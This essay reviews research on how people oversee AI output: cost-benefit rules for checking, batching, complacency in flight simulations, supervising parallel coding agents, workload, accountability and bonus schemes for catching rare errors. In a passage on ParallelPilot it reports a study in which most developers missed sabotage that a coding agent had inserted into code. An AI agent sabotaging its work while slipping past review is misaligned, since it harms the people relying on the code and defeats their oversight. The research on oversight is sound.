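The last study measured how much participants valued the explanations by having them choose between more pay without the highlighted path and less pay with it. They gave up about 17 more credits, out of 100, to have the path in a medium maze than in an easy one. These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect checking, at least among paid online workers with little at stake. But the participants only solved mazes, so the studies did not test how having to switch from other work affects checking.

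The framework can be extended to include that cost. For a single output, a check is worth making when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *s*

*p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check detects the error, and *L* is the loss that catching it would avoid. *c* is the time the check takes, and *s* is the switching cost. *L*, *c* and *s* have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. In the maze studies, larger mazes raised *c*, highlighted paths lowered it, and the bonus raised *L*, while *s* stayed close to zero throughout.

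### An example with invoices

As an invented example, suppose the system misreads 10% of a supplier's invoices, a check detects 80% of the errors, and each missed error takes the company 60 minutes to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of correction time. A 3-minute check is therefore worthwhile for a laboratory participant who already has the invoice open, but not for a clerk who loses another 5 minutes switching tasks, because checking then takes 8 minutes in total.

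The clerk can spend less time per check by saving up invoices and checking them together. Four checks with one switch take 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 minutes, or 4.25 minutes each.

| Situation | Cost per check (minutes) | Value minus cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no switch | 3.00 | +1.80 |
| Office, one at a time | 8.00 | −3.20 |
| Office, batch of two | 5.50 | −0.70 |
| Office, batch of three | 4.67 | +0.13 |
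| Office, batch of four | 4.25 | +0.55 |
| Office, batch of ten | 3.50 | +1.30 |

By the same arithmetic, checking with no switch is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 6.25%, but with a 5-minute switch for each invoice, the rate has to exceed 16.7%. A laboratory finding is most likely to mislead between those rates, where people who sensibly weigh the time against the benefit would check in the experiment but not in the office. Below 6.25%, batching cannot help, because the 3-minute check alone takes more time than it is worth. At an error rate of 2%, for example, a check is worth less than a minute.

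The result is sensitive to the detection rate, which switching may reduce. If attention residue lowered the clerk's detection rate to 60%, a check would be worth only 3.6 minutes, and a batch would have to contain at least nine invoices to be worthwhile. Suppose a one-minute plan for returning to the report restored the rate to 80%. A batch of four would then take 4.5 minutes per check, including the plan, and would again be worthwhile. Leroy and Glomb's studies make this plausible, but they measured decisions about CVs, not the detection of AI errors.

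False alarms also reduce the value of checking. Suppose the clerk wrongly rejects 8% of correct amounts and each mistake takes 10 minutes to sort out. If 90% of amounts are correct, the value of each check falls by 0.9 × 0.08 × 10 = 0.72 minutes, to 4.08 minutes. A batch of four is then no longer worth checking, but a batch of five still is, by a small margin.

### When batching fails

The batch calculation assumes one switch per batch, however many invoices it contains. Task-switching experiments give this some support. Kiesel and colleagues report that in the type Rogers and Monsell used, people are usually slow only on the first trial after a change of task. They also describe experiments in which people became slower and less accurate the longer they kept doing the same task, so a very long batch may lower the detection rate.

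Reconfiguring once may be enough for a whole batch, but each invoice can still need its own context. If finding the order and correspondence for each invoice takes 2 of the 5 minutes, only the other 3 can be shared across the batch. Every check then takes more than 5 minutes, however large the batch, and none is worth making. Batching therefore suits a stack of similar invoices better than the output of several agents working on unrelated jobs.

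Delay is a more serious drawback, because an error can do damage before it is caught. The company may already have paid the supplier, or a colleague may have copied the wrong amount into a budget. Suppose an invoice arrives every half hour, and each hour of waiting makes 10 of the 60 minutes of loss unavoidable. In a batch of four, the average wait is 45 minutes, which reduces the value of each check from 4.8 to 4.2 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes, including switching. A bigger batch takes less time per check but makes invoices wait longer. The best batch size is five, which only breaks even.

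One error can also cause others in the same batch. If an agent misreads a price in one order and reuses it in three more, a clerk who checks the first order promptly prevents the other three errors, while a clerk who waits for all four cannot. So when later outputs build on the first, the first is worth checking immediately, even if the interruption would not seem worthwhile for that output alone.

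A batch of four also needs 17 uninterrupted minutes, and the office workers whom Mark and colleagues observed averaged 11 minutes on a piece of work before they stopped or someone interrupted them. One interruption that adds 5 minutes raises the time per check to 5.5 minutes, which is more than each check is worth. If the clerk checks between two of their own tasks, they have no unfinished work to resume, but they may not have a long enough gap when the invoices arrive.

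### Whether people choose this way

One objection is that clerks do not multiply probabilities before opening an invoice. This hardly matters for a manager deciding how to schedule checks, since the manager can do the sums, but it matters much more for predicting what staff will do if left to themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues claim that people respond to costs and benefits as if they had weighed them, without necessarily calculating consciously. This claim can be tested against how people behave.

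More recent evidence suggests that people skip checks both deliberately and through inattention, and that the same person sometimes does both. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had been doing well. Several described skipping checks on purpose. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, including one who said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

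Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when a visible failure alerted them, but they often missed silent defects and remained confident after only general checks. People can therefore weigh the time a check takes against its benefit and still decide wrongly, because they overestimate how much their checks detect. If the clerk's true detection rate is 40% instead of 80%, a check saves an expected 2.4 minutes, which is less time than it takes even in the laboratory, so checking more often in the same way would only waste more time.

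It is also unclear how far the maze results apply to open-ended work. Harder mazes led people to accept more wrong suggestions, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites a study in which people used less AI-generated text as writing tasks became more demanding. The two findings are compatible, since people can use less AI text without catching more errors. A harder task may also make people expect more mistakes, which would raise *p* along with *c*.

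Habit and cost-weighing are difficult to tell apart while conditions stay the same. A clerk who has learned over months to check one supplier's invoices and skip another's may be following the rule without thinking about it. The difference should show when conditions change. If the company announces that the system has trouble with a supplier's new invoice format, a clerk who weighs costs will check more of that supplier's invoices the same day, without changing how they check the rest. A clerk acting from habit will carry on as before, perhaps until an error causes trouble.

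Changing only the switching cost is a more direct test. Suppose the same invoices sometimes appear while the clerk is writing and sometimes just after the clerk finishes a task. If the clerk weighs that cost, they should check more often in the second case, and more often still when several similar invoices are waiting. Someone who always checks at four o'clock, or whenever a notification appears, would show neither pattern.

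The rule also predicts that higher stakes will matter more when errors are common. Suppose a single check takes 8 minutes in total. At a 10% error rate, doubling the loss to 120 minutes raises the value of a check from 4.8 to 9.6 minutes, which makes it worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, the value rises only from 0.48 to 0.96 minutes, so the clerk should still skip it. A clerk who uses a simpler rule, such as always checking large amounts, would start checking in both cases.

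The bonus study with mazes comes close to such a test, because each participant worked for the low bonus in one half of the session and the high bonus in the other. Their behaviour changed with the bonus, which a fixed habit cannot explain. But they had first seen the mazes that day, so they had no old habit to overcome, unlike a clerk who has approved the same supplier's invoices every week for a year.

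## Allowing for divided attention and several AI agents at once

The rule for deciding when to check assumes that a clerk can leave other work and return to it later, which isn't possible in some jobs. A dispatcher has to keep answering calls while an AI system assigns the drivers, and a developer may have three coding agents running at once. Single-session studies usually leave out such work, so their participants may catch errors that someone with divided attention would miss.

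### Monitoring alongside other tasks

The best-known evidence for this comes from a flight simulation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked at a computer for four 30-minute sessions. In one experiment, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated routine that monitored four gauges.

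*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes how 24 adults monitored gauges with the help of an automated routine. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from the middle of its gauge. The routine usually caught the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

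For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant: it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, or 9 of the 16 in every block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block, people with the steady routine caught fewer of the faults it missed. People with the changing routine were catching more than 80% of those faults after the fourth block. The researchers turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The steady-routine group then improved but still did worse than the other group.

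When participants had only the gauges to supervise, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied. An experiment with the gauges alone would therefore have overstated how many failures busy people catch and suggested that steady reliability does no harm. A company that compares two AI systems in a single-task test could likewise find no difference between them, even though one leads to many more missed errors once staff have other work.

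Parasuraman and colleagues called the poor detection "complacency". They suggested that people form a fixed view of a system when they first meet it, and that the system's unchanging behaviour reinforces it. But they had told participants to concentrate on the target and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. They had also said that the routine was not fully reliable and that participants had to catch what it missed. A fault lasted ten seconds, so catching every one would have meant looking at the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes. With the more reliable routine, participants would have found only two faults in those 60 glances, so some of the misses may reflect a sensible division of attention.

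One result counts against that reading. The less reliable of the two steady routines missed seven faults per block, so checking the gauges revealed a missed fault more often. People who weighed effort against results should have checked more and caught a larger share, but the two steady groups did not differ significantly. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. However, with only 24 people across four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

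The set-up resembles some kinds of AI oversight more than others. A participant who was looking at the fuel tanks during the ten seconds when a fault was showing lost the chance to catch it. Someone who has to stop an agent before it deletes a file or sends an email can lose the chance in the same way. A misread invoice, however, stays in the queue until the clerk opens it, so other work makes the clerk late or hasty but leaves the error there to be found. The instructions are closer to ordinary workplace practice, since companies often introduce an AI system so that staff can concentrate on something else.

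Experience may not solve the problem. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that attention is central to complacency, which arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Practice did help with a related problem in a separate experiment in the 1992 report, where participants monitored the gauges without automation. They did better when the computer took over the joystick task, but this advantage faded as they gained practice. Practice may therefore help people do three tasks at once without teaching them to supervise a machine that does one of them.

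Not all the early experiments on automation have held up. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a 2021 team could not reproduce the pattern Muir and Moray reported in 1996 for people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. That study was about trust, so the failed replication does not count directly against the flight-simulation result, but it is still a reason not to base a staffing decision on one small experiment from 1993. The direction of the effect is plausible for most offices with competing work, but these experiments don't show how much to reduce a laboratory detection rate.

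### How many agents one person can handle

One person can supervise several agents because each runs on its own for a while. Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use two quantities. The first is neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The second is the effort of dealing with the robot, which is roughly the time each interaction takes.

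Suppose an agent needs *a* minutes of attention and then runs unattended for *u* minutes. It occupies the person for *a* minutes out of every *a* + *u*, or a fraction *a* / (*a* + *u*) of their time. The number of agents that would fill all of the person's time is one divided by that fraction:

number of agents = (*a* + *u*) / *a* = *u* / *a* + 1

Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out. The added one is the agent that the person is dealing with while the others run.

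In a hypothetical example, an analyst's agents can each work for 12 minutes before they need a decision, and each visit takes 3 minutes. The fan-out, or the number of agents the analyst can keep working, is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. The analyst visits all five in 15 minutes and returns to the first just as it stops. If the analyst also needs a minute at each visit to remember what that agent was doing, a visit takes 4 minutes and the fan-out falls to 12 / 4 + 1 = 4.

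Keeping the fifth agent would not increase output. A round would take 20 minutes, and each agent would be idle for 4 of them, waiting for the analyst. On average three agents would be running at any moment, the same as with four agents. Without the extra minute of reorientation per visit, an average of four of the five would be running, so that minute reduces the agents' output by a quarter.

Real capacity is usually lower than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that agents need attention at convenient intervals, but if two stop at once, one has to wait. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that each visit takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to remember. And a robot can look effective while it is heading into a dead end. A coding agent can likewise keep working on the wrong approach, and nobody knows that its neglect time has run out until they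 check.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. They put simulated robots in random places and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use, where people stepped in when they saw trouble coming, or gave the robots short errands because they did not trust them with long ones. For the same reasons, an AI agent's longest unattended run in a product demonstration probably overstates how long people will leave it unattended at work.

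Olsen and Wood estimated the attention each visit to a robot takes by dividing the time robots stayed active after each command by the average number active when a person had more robots than they could keep busy. If, according to an office's logs, agents run for 12 minutes after each instruction and three are running on average, a visit takes about 4 minutes. Olsen and Wood trusted this estimate only for comparing interfaces, not as an exact time.

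Fan-out is a limit on capacity and contains nothing about the quality of each check. It even rewards skimming, because shorter visits raise the number of agents. Suppose that each visit involves checking one output, that 10% of outputs are wrong, and that a proper 3-minute check catches 70% of the errors while a 1-minute glance catches 30%. (These figures are also invented.)

| Visit | Agents | Outputs checked per hour | Errors caught per hour | Errors that pass per hour |
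|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-minute check | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3-minute check plus 1 minute of reorientation | 4 | 15 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 1-minute glance | 13 | 60 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The analyst who glances at each output finishes three times as many as the one who spends 3 minutes on each, but lets through seven times as many errors. The first analyst would still rank higher on a dashboard that counted finished outputs, or even errors caught.

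### A test with parallel coding agents

Some developers already supervise several agents as part of their normal work. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced coders at a research organisation, half of them PhD interns. On average, the coders spent 45% of their coding time running several agents at once, and eight of them usually ran three. They started extra sessions mainly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for an agent to finish.

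All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They often discovered that an agent had stopped some time earlier to ask a question. One "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in one window after concentrating on another. Several kept written notes of each agent's instructions and progress so they could resume where they had left off.

Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, around these habits. It plans which tasks can run side by side without conflicting, logs each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. They tested it with 16 developers, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (written requests for changes to a program) with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes to complete six others without it. The order of the two sessions varied between participants,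 as did the project they worked on with ParallelPilot.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I was context-switching, not progressing" (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
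| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and participants felt that they switched less, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control, but any such improvement was clearly smaller than the improvement in noticing when an agent needed something.

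Participants did not have to review any code, and the study did not measure whether they found defects or how accurately they verified the code. The researchers checked the recordings and the code only to confirm that participants had made a real change for each ticket they reported as finished. A ticket with a hidden bug could therefore count towards the 63%. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

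Olsen and Wood's breakdown of a visit helps to explain this pattern. They divide the time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. ParallelPilot makes the choice easier and shortens the recall. Judging whether an agent's code is right is part of working out what to do, and a list of finished and waiting agents helps little with that. A tool of this kind can raise the number of agents a person handles without changing how well they check each one.

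The dashboard could even make checks worse. Two participants said that switching between windows to check on the agents had helped them remember each one's task, and the dashboard gave them less need to switch. Another described "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth felt inclined to keep moving forward and was less likely to inspect the work deeply. These remarks come from a few people after 20 minutes with a new tool, but they suggest that reducing switches has a drawback when overseers also rely on them to keep up with the work.

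The short sessions probably made parallel work look easier than it is, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, because participants did not have to recall a session they had left hours earlier. But 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so some of them might have done more if they had been given more. Long and colleagues also cite a six-week deployment of three research agents in which the amount of information overwhelmed users, and a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents. In that study, 94% of the developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted, most often because they did little review of the code. Measuring throughput would not have revealed the sabotage.

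### Workload and reliance

A reviewer with a queue has a reason to hurry even without switching between tasks, because every minute spent on one case delays the next. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) ran a laboratory experiment on how this pressure affects the use of AI advice. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. The researchers also interviewed staff at an education company to understand how such advice works in practice.

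Snyder and colleagues had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, participants saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others, and most could ask an algorithm for its choice. The instructions for one of the busiest groups describe five rounds of five minutes, with a new customer joining a visible queue every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more when customers liked the joke and when the wait was short.

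A heavier load and a better algorithm each made participants more willing to take the algorithm's advice. Only participants with both worked faster than people with no algorithm, and they became especially quick in the later rounds as they increasingly defaulted to the advice.

This is evidence that people relied on the AI more, but not necessarily that they relied on it too much. People with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people with no algorithm, so taking its advice more often was probably sensible. People with the worse algorithm did slightly worse than those with none. The same pressure can therefore improve or harm decisions, depending on how good the AI is.

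Part of the effect may also come from learning. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Snyder and colleagues, reports that the effect of load grew over time because participants with more customers got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. Participants saw the payoff for each customer immediately after serving them. A clerk with a long queue of invoices also sees more of the system's output than a colleague with a short one, but may not hear for months whether an approved amount was wrong, and so would feel the time pressure without learning when to trust the system.

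Field data on workload can show how people respond to pressure on an ordinary working day, though they often record speed and not accuracy. Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed 145,995 text chats between customers and service employees. Employees took longer to respond when customers gave them more information or expressed more emotion. Rafaeli and colleagues use this to challenge the assumption that the number of customers is the same as the amount of work. They did not study AI advice or missed errors, but the point also applies to reviewing an AI agent's work, where ten one-line answers may take less effort than one 20-page report.

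Queue length can also mislead, because it can grow much faster than the work. In the simplest mathematical model, where items arrive at random and take a random time to check, the average number of items waiting or in progress is *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work requires. When *r* rises from 60% to 90%, the work grows by half, but the average queue grows sixfold, from 1.5 items to 9. If reviewers can see the queue, as participants in the joke experiment could, and respond to its length, a modest rise in work might change their behaviour a great deal.

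### Telling a heavy workload from frequent switching

A heavy workload takes up nearly all of a person's available time or exceeds it. It differs from frequent task switching, which can happen even when people have plenty of time. A clerk who checks 100 similar invoices in a morning has a heavy workload but hardly switches tasks, while a clerk who checks ten between phone calls over a day has a light workload but switches constantly. The joke experiment added pressure without adding a second task, so it provides little evidence about people like the second clerk. The flight simulation combined a heavy workload with frequent switching by requiring people to divide their attention between three tasks that never paused.

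If the two clerks weigh effort against results, they should behave differently. The first has already switched to invoices, so when time is short, that clerk should make shorter or fewer checks throughout the stack. The second still has to switch, and so should skip an invoice that arrives alone but check several that arrive together. Batching checks therefore helps only the second clerk, while the first needs fewer invoices, more time or a colleague.

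Switching between tasks also adds to the workload, so its effects are easy to confuse with those of having too much work. In the earlier invoice example, a check took 3 minutes and a switch took 5. If 12 invoices arrive every hour, checking them in one stack takes 41 minutes, including a single switch. Checking them in three batches of four takes 51 minutes. Checking each invoice as it arrives takes 96 minutes, so the queue grows every hour. A manager who looked only at the queue might hire a second clerk when checking invoices in batches would be enough.

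## Allowing for accountability, incentives and authority in an organisation

The invoice examples valued a missed error at the 60 minutes of staff time the company loses. The clerk may value it differently. If another department corrects wrong payments and nobody traces them back, a missed error has no consequences for the clerk, and a 3-minute check only takes up the clerk's time. If the manager reviews every wrong payment at a Monday meeting, the same check may be worth far more to the clerk than to the company. The two offices could have the same AI system, with the same error rate, and equally skilled clerks.

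Laboratory studies usually leave out the personal consequences a reviewer would face if the company lost money. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that performance metrics, rewards and accountability structures may shape how people rely on AI, and that attempts to improve reliance have mostly focused on how individuals think and what information they receive. There is therefore less evidence on organisational factors than on displays and explanations, and some of the organisational evidence predates modern AI.

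### Who gets the blame

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their work to someone. This could make them check more, but the effect depends on which mistakes they expect to answer for. Suppose a clerk has looked at a smudged invoice and puts the probability that the system misread it at *P*. Accepting the amount brings blame *F* if it is wrong, and changing it brings blame *O* if it was right. A clerk who only wants to avoid blame will change the amount when *P* × *F* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *O*, which is the same as:

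*P* > *O* / (*F* + *O*)

If the company blames the clerk equally for changing a correct amount and for missing a wrong one, the clerk changes any amount that is more likely wrong than right. If it blames the clerk three times as much for changing a correct amount, the clerk has to be 75% sure an amount is wrong before changing it, and more errors get through. If it blames the clerk three times as much for missing a wrong amount, the clerk needs to be only 25% sure, and changes many amounts that were right. Accountability can increase over-reliance or under-reliance without making anyone more or less careful.

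*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared several kinds of accountability in a simulated flight task with a computer aid. It counted omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid has not flagged it, and commission errors, in which people follow the aid despite better information. Participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for response times or for a separate tracking task did not have this benefit. An office that judges its staff by invoices processed per hour is holding them accountable for speed, which did not reduce these errors in the study.

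The result only partly held for professionals. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes its result in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable.

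The comparison among pilots was not randomised, and careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may also already feel so answerable for their flying that an experimenter's instruction adds little. In that case, a laboratory study of students would overstate the effect of a new accountability rule on experienced staff. Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment in a thesis as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

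### When others can see who follows the AI

A reviewer may also worry about how following the AI looks to others. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour platform, for what they took to be an ordinary 30-minute job. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". After each choice, an AI system gave its answer, and if the two differed, the worker could keep the first choice or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

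The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would get a second job at double the pay, with a human-resources specialist's scores helping to decide who was chosen. Almog randomly assigned a third of the workers to a group in which the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

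| Measure | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but that choice was no more accurate, and they did not become better at telling good advice from bad. Almog simulated reversing a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose switching was hidden, and their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group. The visible group's additional rejections of AI advice were therefore mostly under-reliance, in a task where the AI was more accurate than every worker alone.

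Almog's model resembles the blame calculation. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below the AI's accuracy. If the evaluator marks people down for switching, that cut-off falls by the penalty, measured in points of accuracy. Workers who later evaluated others applied a penalty of about 0.36 points for every point of AI use, even though their own pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner. If the AI were 85% accurate, a worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of.

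The same model predicts the opposite behaviour where managers reward AI use. Staff would then switch to the AI's answer even when they had good reason to trust their own, and accuracy would again fall. So it matters what a particular manager thinks of people who follow the AI, as well as whether the manager can see them doing it. Visibility might even help in a workplace where staff, unlike these workers, accept too much AI advice to begin with.

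This experiment is closer to a workplace than most, because the workers believed they were doing a real job and had real income at stake. But they had no history with the evaluator. Almog tried to imitate a longer relationship by telling some workers that the evaluator already knew of their good record, and it made no difference. A sentence in the instructions is a weak substitute for two years with the same manager, so a company should not conclude from this that familiarity never helps. Companies should also be wary of asking staff how often they follow AI, because people under-reported their AI use in a university survey that Almog cites.

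### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have a model in which motivating people to review AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Workers see that a careful review will probably find nothing, so they put in less effort unless the reward for finding something is large. In the Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

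Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. In a simple case, *p*, *d* and *c* are the error probability, detection chance and cost of a check from the earlier rule for when to check, except that *c* is now the worker's effort. The company cannot see whether the worker checked, so it pays a bonus *R* for each output that turns out to be correct. Without a check, the output is correct with probability 1 − *p*. With one, the probability is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). Checking raises the chance of the bonus by *p* × *d*, so the worker will check only if:

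*R* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *d*)

In an invented example, checking an invoice takes the clerk €1 worth of effort and detects 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the company €200.

| Error rate | Smallest bonus per correct invoice | Average bonus paid per invoice | Average loss prevented by a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €12.50 | €12.25 | €16.00 |
| 2% | €62.50 | €62.25 | €3.20 |
| 1% | €125.00 | €124.75 | €1.60 |
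| 0.1% | €1,250.00 | €1,249.75 | €0.16 |

At a 10% error rate, the company gains by paying for checks. At 2%, a check is still worth doing, since it prevents €3.20 of losses for €1 of effort, but the company would have to pay the clerk over €62 to get it done. Nearly all of that money rewards the clerk for invoices the AI would have got right anyway. At 0.1%, checking is not worth the effort, so the paradox does not arise.

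A company in the middle of the table has unattractive choices. The Wharton summary lists delaying the better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. More elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the final output, the necessary payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. If bonuses are proportional to correct outputs, the payment grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, which rises a hundredfold between the first and last rows of the table. For other schemes, the proof guarantees only much slower growth, in line with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which triples over the same range.

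Their remedy is to plant errors and pay staff for catching them. If 5% of invoices contain a planted error and a clerk who checks catches 80% of them, a bonus of €25 per catch is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × €25 = €1 per invoice checked, which is enough to make checking worth the effort however accurate the AI is. A bounty on real errors would also avoid paying for the AI's right answers, but at a 0.1% error rate the clerk would earn it only about once in 1,250 invoices, and few people would stay attentive for such a rare reward. Planted errors work only if staff cannot tell them from real ones.

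The model assumes a worker who knows the error rate and cares only about pay and effort. Most clerks are paid a salary, and many would be ashamed to approve a wrong payment, whatever the bonus. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model doesn't test that. Other models give different results on details that matter to a manager. In one version of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), effort stays high as the AI improves and then drops suddenly at a certain level of reliability, so a company could see no warning in its earlier results.

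An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* provides some support for the general idea. It found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Less effort therefore does not always mean more agreement with the AI.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

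In the best-known experiment on this question, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose applicants for a job that required mathematics. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's real mathematical ability. Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Everyone received their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

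Each recruiter judged 44 applications. The first 12 were for practice and came with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32. The figures below add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

| Measure | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
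| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

The time recruiters spent on applications is the result that best fits Bastani and Cachon's model. By the formula above, the bonus needed to motivate a check rises by two-thirds when the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, but all the recruiters had the same bonus. Those with the better AI spent 11 seconds less on each application and followed its advice more often.

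The evidence that recruiters with the better AI also decided less well is much weaker. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Dell'Acqua's own institution, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed the others. But the two groups differed by only one percentage point on right-or-wrong decisions, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap appears only in the score that also counts how confident recruiters were, and even there the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls.

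"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of the recruiters with the better AI. They took about as long as recruiters with no AI, while those with the worse AI slowed down. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*), so they must have rejected many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Following the AI too much was therefore not their main problem, and an employer who made them more sceptical could easily have made their decisions worse.

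Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Any of these words could have affected how long recruiters spent, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the accuracy figures. The experiment also used error rates of 15% and 25%, where the model predicts a modest problem, so it does not show what happens at 1%, where the model predicts a severe one.

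### Authority to overrule the AI

A reviewer with an incentive to find errors may still lack the authority to correct them. Suppose a clerk needs a supervisor's approval to change an amount. Getting approval takes the clerk 30 minutes, and a missed error would later take up 60 minutes of the clerk's time. Asking for approval is then worthwhile only if the clerk is at least 50% sure that the amount is wrong. Requiring approval makes people more likely to accept the AI's output, but it may also prevent some bad corrections, such as those the clerk in the first example made after misreading four smudged invoices. None of the experiments in this section varied people's authority, so the evidence on its effects comes from asking people about their work.

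Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Before the agent started a task, developers set limits on what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete, and then worked out a plan with it. They could also watch it run, and they reviewed the code afterwards. A laboratory study in which people judge whether finished output is right covers only this last stage of oversight.

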